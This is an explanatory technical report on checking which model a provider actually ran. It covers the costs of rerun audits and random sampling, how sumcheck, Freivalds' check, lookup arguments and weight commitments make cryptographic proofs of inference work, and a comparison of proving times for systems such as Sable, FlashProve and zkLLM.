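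This also explains why an audit can be 100 times faster than generation but still use more than 1% as much GPU time. With SGLang in 8 bits, generating the batch of 32 answers takes 44.8 seconds, and a verifier can check one of them in 0.52 seconds, 87 times faster. But the 32 requests share those 44.8 seconds, so each uses only 1.4 seconds of GPU time.

### How the ratio depends on the request

Let P be the number of tokens in the prompt, A the number in the answer, and k the time to decode a token divided by the time to prefill one. Measured in units of the prefill time per token, the inference costs P + kA and the rerun costs P + A, so the overhead is

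R = (P + A) / (P + kA)

For Solberg's program, k is about 120 with one request and about 8 with a batch of 32. For SGLang in 8 bits, k is about 350 with one request and about 17 with a batch of 32. Because decoding is slower than prefill, R is at least 1/k however short the prompt, so an overhead of 1% requires a k of at least 100. With batches of 32, the minimum overhead was about 13% for Solberg's program and 6% for SGLang in 8 bits.

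Long answers to short prompts come closest to this minimum. For a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 4,000, the same speeds give an overhead of 0.9% with Solberg's program and a single request, so the 1% figure is correct here. With 32 requests, the overhead is 14%. SGLang in 8 bits gives 0.3% for a single request and 7% for 32. The overhead is therefore relatively low for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, and high for summaries of long documents.

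Karvonen and colleagues report that prefill is three to five times as fast as decoding in practical services. At those speeds, a rerun would take even more computing time. It would need at least 20% as much as the original inference for any request, and roughly 70% to 80% as much for Solberg's test request.

### How far to trust these percentages

The calculation slightly underestimates prefill time because it scales the time in proportion to length, while attention computation grows with the square of the length. A verifier that checks tokens must also compute vocabulary scores at every position in the answer, whereas ordinary prefill needs them only after the last prompt token. The layer that computes these scores holds about 2.4% of the model's weights, so the extra work is well under 1% of the rerun.

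The programs also introduce errors. Solberg's prefill is 2.7 times slower than SGLang's 8-bit prefill in the batch of 32, which accounts for much of the difference between 57% and 37%. In the 16-bit test, the weights left too little memory for 32 caches, so SGLang ran only about 19 requests at a time. A larger GPU would have decoded faster, raising the 31%.

A low percentage can also mean that the original inference was inefficient. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token, yet Solberg's program decodes it at 5 tokens per second for a single request, five times slower than a dense model of similar total size. A rerun would take about 2% as long as the original inference, but only because decoding was so slow.

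Real traffic is less regular than 32 equal requests that arrive together. In a long conversation, the provider may have cached the earlier turns and need to process only the newest message, while a verifier that checks one reply has to process the whole conversation. If the provider had cached the entire 4,096-token prompt, a rerun on Solberg's program at batch 32 would cost about 14% more than the original reply. A verifier that checked every turn could avoid this extra cost by keeping its own cache.

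EigenAI's verifiers regenerate the answer token by token, so they do not get the prefill saving. Judging by the SGLang figures, each check would take about 15 times as much GPU time as the original inference if the verifiers ran one request at a time and the provider had served 32 at once. They would need to batch their checks to bring the GPU time down to about that of the original.

### Costs outside the ratio

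These percentages are for one verifier. With six verifiers, as in one of VeriLLM's worked examples, the 37% would rise to about 220%, so checking a response would cost more than twice as much as producing it.

Each verifier also needs memory for the weights, even when it has nothing to check. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg quotes, a half-second rerun costs about 0.04 cents, while keeping the GPU available for a 30-day month costs $1,800. If the verifier checks 1,000 responses a day, each check costs 6 cents, more than 150 times the cost of the computation alone. The verifier could instead rent a GPU once a day, load the weights and check all of that day's responses in about nine minutes, but cheating could then go unnoticed for a day. VeriLLM runs inference and verification on the same machines, so checks can use capacity that would otherwise be idle.

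Methods that compare hidden states also need storage. Ong and colleagues calculate that the final hidden states for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B would take 6.7 terabytes. TOPLOC's records for the same requests would take about 3.3 gigabytes, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. VeriLLM keeps the complete hidden states at each boundary where one slice of the model passes its results to the next. For a request of 4,608 tokens to Qwen2.5-32B, this takes 47 megabytes per boundary at two bytes per number, and someone has to send this data and store it until the check is over.

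Jaghouar and colleagues found that creating TOPLOC records for a later audit reduced the provider's throughput by about 1%. This figure does not include the rerun. Their program saves hidden states every 32 tokens and builds the records on the CPU while the GPU continues running the model.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier can reduce all these costs by rerunning only some responses. If it checks a fraction q of them, with m verifiers for each, the overhead is

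q · m · R

With one verifier and a sampling rate of q = 2%, rerunning falls from 37% to 0.7% of the original inference for SGLang in 8 bits, and from 57% to 1.1% for Solberg's program. Sampling can therefore reduce rerunning on a busy server to about 1% of the original inference, although prefill alone does not.

Suppose the provider cheats on 1,000 responses, the verifier selects each response independently with a probability of 2%, and a rerun always recognizes a cheat. Each cheated response then has a 98% chance of escaping the audit, and the chance that all of them escape is

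0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹

or about 2 in a billion. The provider has a 50% chance of being caught within 35 cheated responses and a 95% chance within 149. On average, 49 go unnoticed before the first is found.

The verifier should choose which responses to check only after the provider has returned them and can no longer change any records the check needs. If the provider knew the choice before answering, it could run the correct model for those requests and cheat on the rest. Jaghouar and colleagues rely on contributors' uncertainty about which responses will be checked to make them compute every response honestly.

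For cheating on a steady share of requests, the number of audits need not grow with the size of the service. *VeriLLM* uses a standard bound for random samples:

n ≥ (1/α) · ln(1/δ)

Here n is the number of samples, α is the share of bad items and δ is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If 1% of responses are bad and the verifier accepts a 0.1% chance of missing them all, it needs 691 samples, whether the service answers 100,000 requests or 10 million. For a large service, rerunning them takes negligible compute compared with the original inference, although the verifier still needs the weights and a GPU.

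Reruns are less reliable than in these calculations because they can fail to recognize a cheat. If a rerun recognizes a cheat with probability d, the chance of missing all C cheated responses becomes (1 − qd)ᶜ. If the cheat is so slight that d is only 1%, a 2% audit has an 82% chance of missing all 1,000 cheated responses. Pooling tokens from several responses, as Karvonen and colleagues do, makes small deviations easier to detect, but if the provider cheats on only some of those responses, the honest ones dilute the evidence.

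False alarms also add computation. With *VeriLLM*'s chosen thresholds, its test detects 99.85% of the simulated attacks and flags 1.9% of honest runs. At that rate, auditing 2% of a million honest responses would produce about 380 false alarms, which the verifier would have to investigate with further reruns.

Random audits give little protection against rare, targeted cheating. If a provider alters five responses out of 10 million, a 2% audit has only about a 10% chance of selecting any of them. Any particular answer a customer depends on has a 98% chance of going unchecked, and even if it is audited, the customer may already have acted on it. To protect every response, a verifier has to rerun them all, which incurs the full overhead.

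## How does a cryptographic proof of inference work?

The verifier checks a proof of inference by testing random combinations of the model's numbers instead of the numbers themselves. If even one number is wrong, almost every random combination is wrong.

### Freivalds' check

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A times B equals C. The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, described a cheaper test in 1977. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks that

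A(Br) = Cr

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (2, 3), then Br is (28, 38), and both A(Br) and Cr are (104, 236). If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (104, 239) and the check would fail.

Freivalds' check saves work by ordering the multiplications so that the verifier multiplies a matrix by a vector three times and never has to multiply two matrices. In one step of each layer, Qwen2.5-32B multiplies the hidden states by a 5,120 × 27,648 weight matrix. For 4,096 tokens, this step takes 580 billion multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes 276 million, about 2,100 times fewer. For a single token there is no saving, because the original step already multiplies a vector by a matrix.

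If C is wrong, AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of the entry of r that multiplies this nonzero entry can make the errors in its row cancel. Suppose the verifier does its arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, and draws each entry of r from the 101 possible values. A wrong C then passes with a probability of at most 1 in 101. Real systems draw from far more values.

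The verifier still has to read all of A, B and C, which include the model's weights and its hidden states. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier skip most of that reading.

### Sumcheck, worked through

With sumcheck, a provider can prove the value of a very long sum to a verifier that never adds it up. Working modulo 101, take the polynomial

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂

The provider claims that the values of f add up to 11 when each variable runs over 0 and 1. The claim is true because f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 2, f(0, 1) = 3 and f(1, 1) = 6. The protocol then works as follows.

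1. The provider leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends the result, f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 5X + 3.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this message at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random challenge, 5, and computes 5 · 5 + 3 = 28. The claim is now that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 28.
3. The provider sends f(5, Y) = 10 + 8Y.
4. The verifier checks that 10 + 18 = 28, picks a second challenge, 7, and computes 10 + 56 = 66. The claim is now that f(5, 7) = 66.
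5. The verifier computes f(5, 7) = 10 + 21 + 35 = 66 itself and accepts.

Now suppose the provider claims 12. It cannot send 5X + 3, whose values add up to 11, so it sends another line, such as 2X + 5, whose values 5 and 7 add up to 12. Two different straight lines share at most one point, and modulo 101 these two meet only at X = 68. At the challenge 5, the false line gives 15 and the true one gives 28, so the provider must then defend a second false claim, that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 15. It sends 4 + 7Y, which passes the check because 4 + 11 = 15, but agrees with the true 10 + 8Y only at Y = 95. At the challenge 7, 4 + 7Y gives 53, but the verifier finds that f(5, 7) is 66 and rejects the proof.

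The provider escapes only if one of the two challenges happens to land on the point where its false message agrees with the true one. The chance of this is at most 2/101, or about 2%. In general, Solberg gives the bound

soundness error ≤ nd / |F|

where n is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable, and |F| is the number of values a challenge can take. Sable draws these challenges from about 2¹²⁴ values. A sum of a trillion terms needs 40 variables, so with d = 3 the error would be at most 120/2¹²⁴, or about 2⁻¹¹⁷. The verifier would check 40 short messages instead of adding a trillion numbers.

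The last step of the example was easy because the verifier knew f. In a language model, f depends on weights and hidden states that the verifier doesn't have. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, states that "Sumcheck reduces the size of a claim; it never discharges one." The verifier therefore needs another method to check the claim about the single point.

### Chaining the layers

The polynomial f also encodes the list 0, 2, 3, 6, which are its values at the four combinations of 0 and 1. It is the only polynomial with those values in which no variable is raised to a power above 1. Any list of 2ⁿ numbers has exactly one such polynomial in n variables, called its multilinear extension. The polynomial's value at a random point, such as f(5, 7) = 66, works as a fingerprint of the list, because changing any entry almost certainly changes that value.

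Matrices have multilinear extensions too, and they turn a matrix product into a sum that suits the protocol. The verifier picks a random row point u and a random column point v, and the provider proves that

C(u, v) = Σₖ A(u, k) · B(k, v)

Here k runs over the columns of A. For a hidden state of 5,120 numbers, padded with zeros to 8,192, this takes 13 rounds. The result is two claims, one about a single point of A (the hidden states entering the step) and one about a single point of B (the weights).

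The hidden states entering one step are the output of the previous step, so the claim about A becomes the starting point for the next sumcheck. In Sable, the proof works backwards in this way from the answer, through all the layers, to the prompt. The verifier knows both the answer and the prompt. Each layer also leaves a claim about the weights, which the provider proves using its commitment to them.

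Wang proves each layer separately. Each proof is tied to hashes of the layer's input and output, and each layer's output hash must equal the next layer's input hash. The provider can prove many layers in parallel, but the verifier must check every proof for full soundness, since one wrong layer can change the answer.

Once the provider has the finished answer, it can prove a single pass over the prompt and answer, like the pass a verifier makes in a rerun, and the choice of each token. It doesn't have to prove the decoding steps one by one. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also certify the finished sequence in *DeepProve*. They note that encoding the generation process directly would make the proof's circuit grow with the square of the sequence's length or require computationally heavy modelling of memory.

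A proof covers only the statement that its verifier checks, and systems differ here. Sable proves every token of the answer, the sampling and the stopping rule. FlashProve, the system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by default proves only one token, the most probable successor to a given text. According to Solberg, an optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser test than whether each was the most probable. FlashProve does not check sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply. (Song's FlashProve-Next is a separate project.)

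### From floating point to integers

Sumcheck requires exact equality, but two honest floating-point runs can differ, so the provider has no single function F to prove. Solberg therefore defines an integer version of the model in which every rounding step has exactly one permitted result.

In this version, each weight is a whole number from −127 to 127 multiplied by a power of two, called the scale. A weight of 0.37 could become 47 × 2⁻⁷, which is about 0.367. All the weights that contribute to one output share a scale, so the computer can add up whole numbers, which give the same total in any order, and apply the scale once at the end.

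The integers must also stay smaller than the prime that the proof uses. If the prime were 101, for example, 60 + 60 would equal 19, so a provider could claim 19 as the sum. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, and Solberg shows that no sum in the linear layers can reach 2²⁹, or about 537 million. Every other step needs a similar bound. If an unusual prompt pushes a value out of range, the function is undefined and even an honest provider can't produce a proof.

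The integer model only approximates the original. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stay within 1.7 points of the originals. The provider has to serve this integer model. If it served the floating-point model and proved the integer one, the two would sometimes choose different tokens, and Song points out that an honest provider could not then prove its answer. Song's alternative keeps the floating-point model and checks randomly chosen steps against rounding limits.

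### Lookup tables for rounding and softmax

Sumcheck works on additions and multiplications, but a model also has to round numbers and compute exponentials. For rounding, the provider supplies the result and the remainder. To show that 1,003 divided by 16 rounds to 63, it writes 1,003 = 16 · 63 − 5 and proves that the remainder, −5, lies between −8 and 7. A provider that claimed 62 would need a remainder of 11, which is outside that range.

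The proof that a remainder is allowed is a lookup argument, which shows that every value the provider used appears in a fixed table. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the provider used the values 2, 2 and 3. It also states how often it used each entry, here twice for 2 and once for 3. Sable uses a method called LogUp, which compares two sums of fractions:

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3)

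The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by its count. If the provider had used 7, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7), and no choice of counts on the right could match it. The provider commits to its values and counts, the verifier picks a random Z, and a series of sumchecks proves that the two sums are equal at that Z.

For exponentials, each row of the table pairs an input with its output. A random number β combines the pair (x, y) into the single value x + βy, and the same argument applies. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights for the earlier tokens, then becomes a few exact steps. The provider subtracts each score from the highest one and looks up the exponential, which Solberg stores as a whole number out of 1,024. Leaving out a scaling factor, scores that are 0, 1 and 2 below the maximum give 1,024, 377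 and 139. These total 1,540, so the three tokens get weights of about 66%, 24% and 9%. A second table, of reciprocals, replaces the division. Wang also uses tables for softmax and normalization, with 16-bit entries, and measured almost no loss of accuracy.

LogUp fails if the number of lookups reaches the prime. Modulo 101, for instance, 101 copies of a forbidden fraction add up to zero, so the check misses them. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, Sable makes about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times its prime, so Solberg splits them into chunks of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

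### Committing to the weights once

The chain of sumchecks leaves some claims to check, such as "the polynomial for this weight table equals 66 at the point (5, 7)". A plain Merkle tree over the weights isn't enough to check one, because the value depends on every weight in the table. Sable therefore encodes the weights before hashing them. The provider treats a list of N weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at 2N points. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than N points, so changing one weight changes more than half of the encoded values. A few random openings are then likely to reveal the change.

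To prove the value at a point, the provider folds the list in half once for each coordinate. With a coordinate r, each pair (a, b) becomes (1 − r)a + rb. For the list 0, 2, 3, 6 from the sumcheck example, folding with r = 5 turns (0, 2) into 10 and (3, 6) into 18. Folding again with r = 7 turns (10, 18) into 66, which is f(5, 7). The provider commits to an encoded version of each shorter list, and the verifier opens random positions (153 in Sable) to check that each list follows from the one before.

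The provider commits to the weights once per model, and every later proof opens the same commitment. The hidden states depend on the request, so each proof needs a new commitment to them.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

So far, the verifier sends challenges while the provider builds the proof. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the provider instead generates each challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent up to that point. In the sumcheck example, it would hash the statement and the message 5X + 3 to get the first challenge. It can't adapt the message to the challenge, because changing the message would change the challenge. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later by recomputing the hashes.

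The hash must cover the whole statement, including the prompt, the answer and the commitment to the weights. If it left out the answer, a provider could see the challenges and then look for a false answer that fits them.

A cheating provider can also try many false messages in private and keep one whose challenge fails to expose it. With an error of 2/101, this would take about 50 attempts on average. In general, Q attempts raise the soundness error from ε to at most about Qε. Starting from Sable's 2⁻¹⁰³, a provider that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would have at most a 2⁻⁴³ chance of success, about one in 9 trillion. Solberg's 2⁻¹⁰³ already accounts for a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes to solve, which makes each attempt at the final openings require much more computation.

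### Zero knowledge

A sound proof can still leak the weights. Each Sable proof opens 153 random groups of four encoded values from every column of weights. Any half of a column's encoded values is enough to compute all its weights, and a client has seen about half after the 19,000 proofs mentioned earlier. Sumcheck messages such as 5X + 3 and 10 + 8Y also reveal information, because they depend on the provider's data.

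To prevent this, a provider can mix in random numbers. In sumcheck, for example, the provider can commit to a random polynomial. The verifier then chooses a multiplier, and the provider multiplies the real polynomial by it, adds the random one, and proves the combined sum. The messages then look random, but a false claim about the original sum still makes the claim about the combined sum false for almost every multiplier. The openings and final values need similar masking.

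A proof is zero knowledge if a program called a simulator, given only the public statement, can produce transcripts that nobody can tell apart from real ones. Because the simulator doesn't know the weights, a real transcript can't contain anything useful about them. A real provider can't use the simulator's method to forge a proof, because only the simulator may choose the challenges before the messages.

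Zero knowledge makes proofs suitable for companies that keep their models secret, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is intended for this use. However, it can limit how many requests a commitment can serve. Solberg reports a maximum of 688,127 batches of requests for FlashProve's hiding commitment. Wang notes that zero knowledge doesn't hide the customer's prompt from the provider, because the provider needs it to run the model.

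A provider can leak information even if every proof it publishes is correct and carefully made. Song observes that whether a proof exists can depend on hidden values. For example, a proof may fail when a near-tie makes the integer and floating-point models disagree. Someone who sends many prompts and records the failures gradually learns about the model. For the same reason, Song requires that a proof's size and the time it takes to arrive reveal nothing secret.

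### What the customer has to trust

A customer who runs the verifier does not have to trust anyone else who checks the provider, because a false proof will fail on the customer's own computer even if all the other checkers are colluding with the provider. If the customer lets somebody else do the checking, the customer has to trust that party. Apart from this, the guarantee rests on three assumptions.

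The first assumption is that the cryptography is secure. In Sable and FlashProve, this depends mainly on hash functions, which keep the commitments binding. The analysis of Fiat–Shamir also idealizes the hash as a perfectly random function. Other systems, such as zkLLM, an earlier proof system for language models, use commitments based on elliptic curves. Their proofs are short, but a large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem their security depends on.

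The second assumption is that the verifier program is correct. Even a small omission can make the proof unreliable. For instance, if the program did not limit the number of lookups per chunk, a provider could get it to accept forbidden values.

Third, the commitment must belong to the intended model. Otherwise, a provider that supplies its own commitment can run a cheaper model and still produce a valid proof. Solberg's verifier consults a public registry that holds the commitment and a hash of the lookup tables and other constants. The hash matters as much as the commitment because a provider that could choose the exponential table could change how the model computes attention. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute both values instead of trusting the registry.

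### What Lean covers

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step, for FlashProve's main security guarantees. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), one reason was that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had helped build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

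The Lean proofs cover FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge as a protocol. They also cover a slow verifier written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Customers would normally run a faster verifier written in C++, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof the team tried, but no theorem shows that they agree on every input. The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified either. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could cause proofs of true statements to be rejected or leak weights through faulty masking.

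An auditor also has to read the Lean statements by hand to confirm that the theorems describe the right thing, because the paper, the Lean version and the running code could differ, and Anthropic does not promise that they match. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends extra tests whenever an AI wrote the Lean code.

Song labels each claim in FlashProve-Next by the kind of support it has. For example, Lean checks parts of the soundness argument and the sampling rules, but Song assumes that the GPU programs stay within their stated rounding limits and supports this with measurements. About 3.8 million checks on five models produced no false rejections. The simulator needed to establish zero knowledge for the newest version of the prover is still an open item.

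Users must also trust Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs. In August 2026, developers found bugs in the kernel that could have let false proofs through. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof with several independent programs. One of these kernels has its own proof of consistency.

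Such proofs can also cover the software that people actually run. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's encryption library, down to its unmodified machine code. The proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean and relies on 26,000 lines of specifications and machine-code definitions that Lean cannot check against the real world. A similar proof for FlashProve's C++ verifier would replace the comparison on test cases with a guarantee for every input.

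## What do proofs of inference cost?

In 2024, the proof system zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one pass of Llama 2-13B over 2,048 tokens. The one-time commitment to the weights took another 986 seconds. The pass takes about 53 trillion operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the pass would take 0.17 seconds at full speed and perhaps twice that in practice. The proof therefore took roughly 2,400 to 4,700 times as long as the pass.

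Proofs from Sable and FlashProve, among the fastest systems of 2026, are reported to be 17 to 94 times slower than inference, although the published ratios don't all measure the same thing. For these systems, the common claim that proofs are thousands of times slower is out of date. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of proof costs, also gives an outdated figure for them, putting the difference at several orders of magnitude.

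### Where the extra work comes from

AI chips are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A proof needs exact arithmetic modulo a prime, and in zkLLM the prime is about 256 bits, so each multiplication has to be split into many smaller ones. According to Xia and colleagues, until very recently proving programs ran almost entirely on the GPU's ordinary integer units and left the much faster tensor cores unused. Newer systems save time by using smaller primes, 31 bits in Sable and 64 bits in FlashProve.

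A proof also has to account for intermediate values that ordinary inference discards. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to 117 billion numbers, of which only 34 billion are weights, and makes 108 billion table lookups. It has to encode and hash every committed number. For 16,384 tokens, the intermediate values take up several terabytes, more than the GPU's 96 GB of memory can hold. Solberg's program therefore stores only the values at the boundaries between layers and recomputes the rest of each layer three times, when the proof needs it.

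Some of the work of producing a proof doesn't depend on how many tokens the proof covers. When Xia and colleagues measured proofs of fine-tuning, the work of opening the weight commitments stayed nearly constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens. Providers can therefore reduce the work per request by proving several requests together.

### Small models

Much of the research still uses GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Qu and colleagues' system, zkGPT, proves one pass of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a CPU server. They report speedups of 185 and 279 times over two earlier systems. Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that the pass covered 32 tokens, which gives 0.68 seconds per token. One pass yields only one new token, so Gailly and colleagues call zkGPT a partial implementation.

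DeepProve proves every token of a generated answer. On CPU servers, it proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving a 32-billion-parameter model's output would take about 90 seconds per token on one server. Sable takes 0.02 seconds per token for a model of that size, but it runs on a GPU, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

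NanoZK has the smallest proofs. For a model the size of GPT-2, Wang reports 43 seconds of proving, a proof of 6.9 kilobytes and 23 milliseconds of verification. This is 52 times faster than EZKL, a general tool for proving neural networks. When proving every layer would take too much computation, Wang suggests proving only some, chosen by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's output depends on particular weights. The provider could then change the layers it didn't prove.

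In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) break a model into standard operations, each with its own proof method, so that the same parts can be reused for different models. They report smaller proofs than earlier systems and verification that takes less computation. They describe their proofs, which need no exchange of messages with the verifier, as competitive in efficiency with proofs that do.

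### Sable

Solberg measured Sable on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Each test sequence was a prompt of random tokens followed by 16 generated tokens, and the proof covered all 16 and the stopping rule. Real text took the same time as random tokens, and sampling at temperature 1 added nothing measurable. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Sequences in the proof | Proving time | Proving time ÷ time in Solberg's integer engine | Proof size | Verification, one CPU core | GPU cost |
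|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 50 | 141 MB | 19 s | 6.4 cents |
| Four of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 45 | 251 MB | 27 s | 17.6 cents |
| One of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 | 362 MB | 40 s | 28 cents |

The smallest of these proofs is 134.8 MiB (141 MB). The costs assume a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, at which a rerun costs about 0.04 cents.

Proving one long sequence takes 57% longer than proving four shorter ones with the same total length, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. If proving time has one part proportional to length and another proportional to its square, then based on these two times, a conversation of 131,072 tokens would take nearly four hours to prove and cost about $10. Sable can't produce that proof on this GPU, which runs out of memory at 32,768 tokens.

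Solberg estimated that the necessary work would take 38 seconds for the shortest test and 254 seconds for the longest. The measured times were 92.5 and 398 seconds. Part of the gap at 4,096 tokens comes from small steps that leave the GPU idle, so better software could probably make short proofs faster still.

### FlashProve and the cost per checked token

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The weights don't fit on one GPU, so the program streams them from about 290 GB of ordinary memory. On a single H100 with 24 CPU cores, it proves 24 windows of 1,024 tokens in about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens per second. Each window gets its own 18.8 MB proof, which hides the weights. Pogorelec reports that verification takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on one. Committing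 to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin. FlashProve's throughput is more than 5,000 times higher.

Proving speed depends heavily on batching requests. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists 17.4 tokens per second for a single window and 111 for a batch of 24. Proving a request alone would take about 59 seconds and use more than six times as much GPU time as proving it in a batch.

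The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token the model reads, but by default each proof checks only one output token. Each checked token therefore takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time (223 seconds divided by 24) and has its own 18.8 MB proof. The provider would need 500 proofs to apply this test to every token of a 500-token answer. At full window length, they would take 77 minutes of GPU time and 9.4 GB of storage, and the customer would spend over two hours verifying them.

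FlashProve's optional, looser test needs only one proof for the whole reply. If that proof takes about as long per window as a default proof, the proving time for the same 500 tokens falls from 77 minutes to 9.3 seconds. Sable applies its exact test to every generated token. For a 4,096-token sequence that includes a 512-token answer, it takes 0.18 seconds per checked token.

### Why the published ratios differ

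Anthropic's comparison divides FlashProve's GPU time by that of vLLM, which ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. The ratio was about 72 across the runs and 94 at vLLM's heaviest load. Song points out that the comparison divides by prefill time, which makes the ratio high. Solberg's ratios of 41 to 50 come from dividing by the time of a slower engine that runs the integer model, and they include decoding 16 tokens.

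A single Sable proof can have an overhead anywhere from 5 to 200, depending on the inference it is compared with. The proof in this table always takes 92.5 seconds and covers 4,096 tokens. The last two rows use the serving speeds that Solberg measured for 512-token answers:

| Inference used as the denominator | GPU time per request | Overhead of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Integer engine, 16 tokens generated | 1.86 s | 50 |
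| SGLang in 8 bits, 16 tokens generated | 1.06 s | 87 |
| SGLang in 8 bits, prefill only | 0.46 s | 200 |
| SGLang in 8 bits, 512 tokens generated, one request at a time | 20.6 s | 4.5 |
| SGLang in 8 bits, 512 tokens generated, 32 requests at once | 1.3 s | 69 |

Solberg rounds the second of these to 90. Inference time depends on how the tokens are split between prompt and answer, but proving time barely does. The overhead of 4.5 is low because the GPU is mostly idle during the inference, so 69 is the better guide for a busy commercial service.

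Sable's overhead is 200 times prefill for one sequence and about 140 times per sequence in a group of four. FlashProve's is 72 to 94 times prefill in batches of 24, but would be around 460 times for a window proved alone. The two systems were still measured on different models and GPUs. FlashProve's figures also include making the proofs zero-knowledge, while Sable's are for longer texts, where attention accounts for more of the computation.

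The default setting can bring FlashProve's overhead back into the thousands. Suppose a request has a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, and decoding takes 17 times as long per token as prefill, as it did in SGLang's batch of 32. Proving every answer token separately would then take about 4,000 times as long as the inference, compared with about 8 times as long for one proof of the whole answer.

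The lowest published ratio, 17, is for Sable's proof of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It is low because Solberg's engine decodes this model slowly. The proof itself takes 84.7 seconds, only slightly less than the proof for the dense Qwen2.5-32B. The ratio to prefill alone on the same engine is 41.

### Comparing proving times directly

To avoid the problem of denominators, Solberg divides proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. zkLLM took 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for Qwen2.5-32B, and FlashProve took 0.56 picoseconds for Maverick. Some of the improvement since 2024 comes from hardware, because Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's.

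A startup called Attestable reports a similar speed. It launched in August 2026 with early results on one H100 and a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Xia and colleagues report that Attestable proves 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, or about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter and token. Three teams have reached nearly the same proving time per parameter and token for models of very different sizes, so any one of the figures is unlikely to be the result of chance.

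The following table gives the main figures for each system. Dashes mark values that neither Solberg nor Xia and colleagues list.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2-13B | 1 A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 0.2 MB | – | One pass |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 s, probably for 32 tokens | – | – | One pass |
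| NanoZK | GPT-2 size | – | 43 s | 6.9 KB | 0.02 s | One pass, layer by layer |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.34 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Whole generated sequence |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 1 H100 | 0.019 s per token | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | – | Output of the committed model |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1 H100 | 223 s for 24 × 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per window | 17 s | One next token, by default |
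| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | Every generated token, sampling and stopping |

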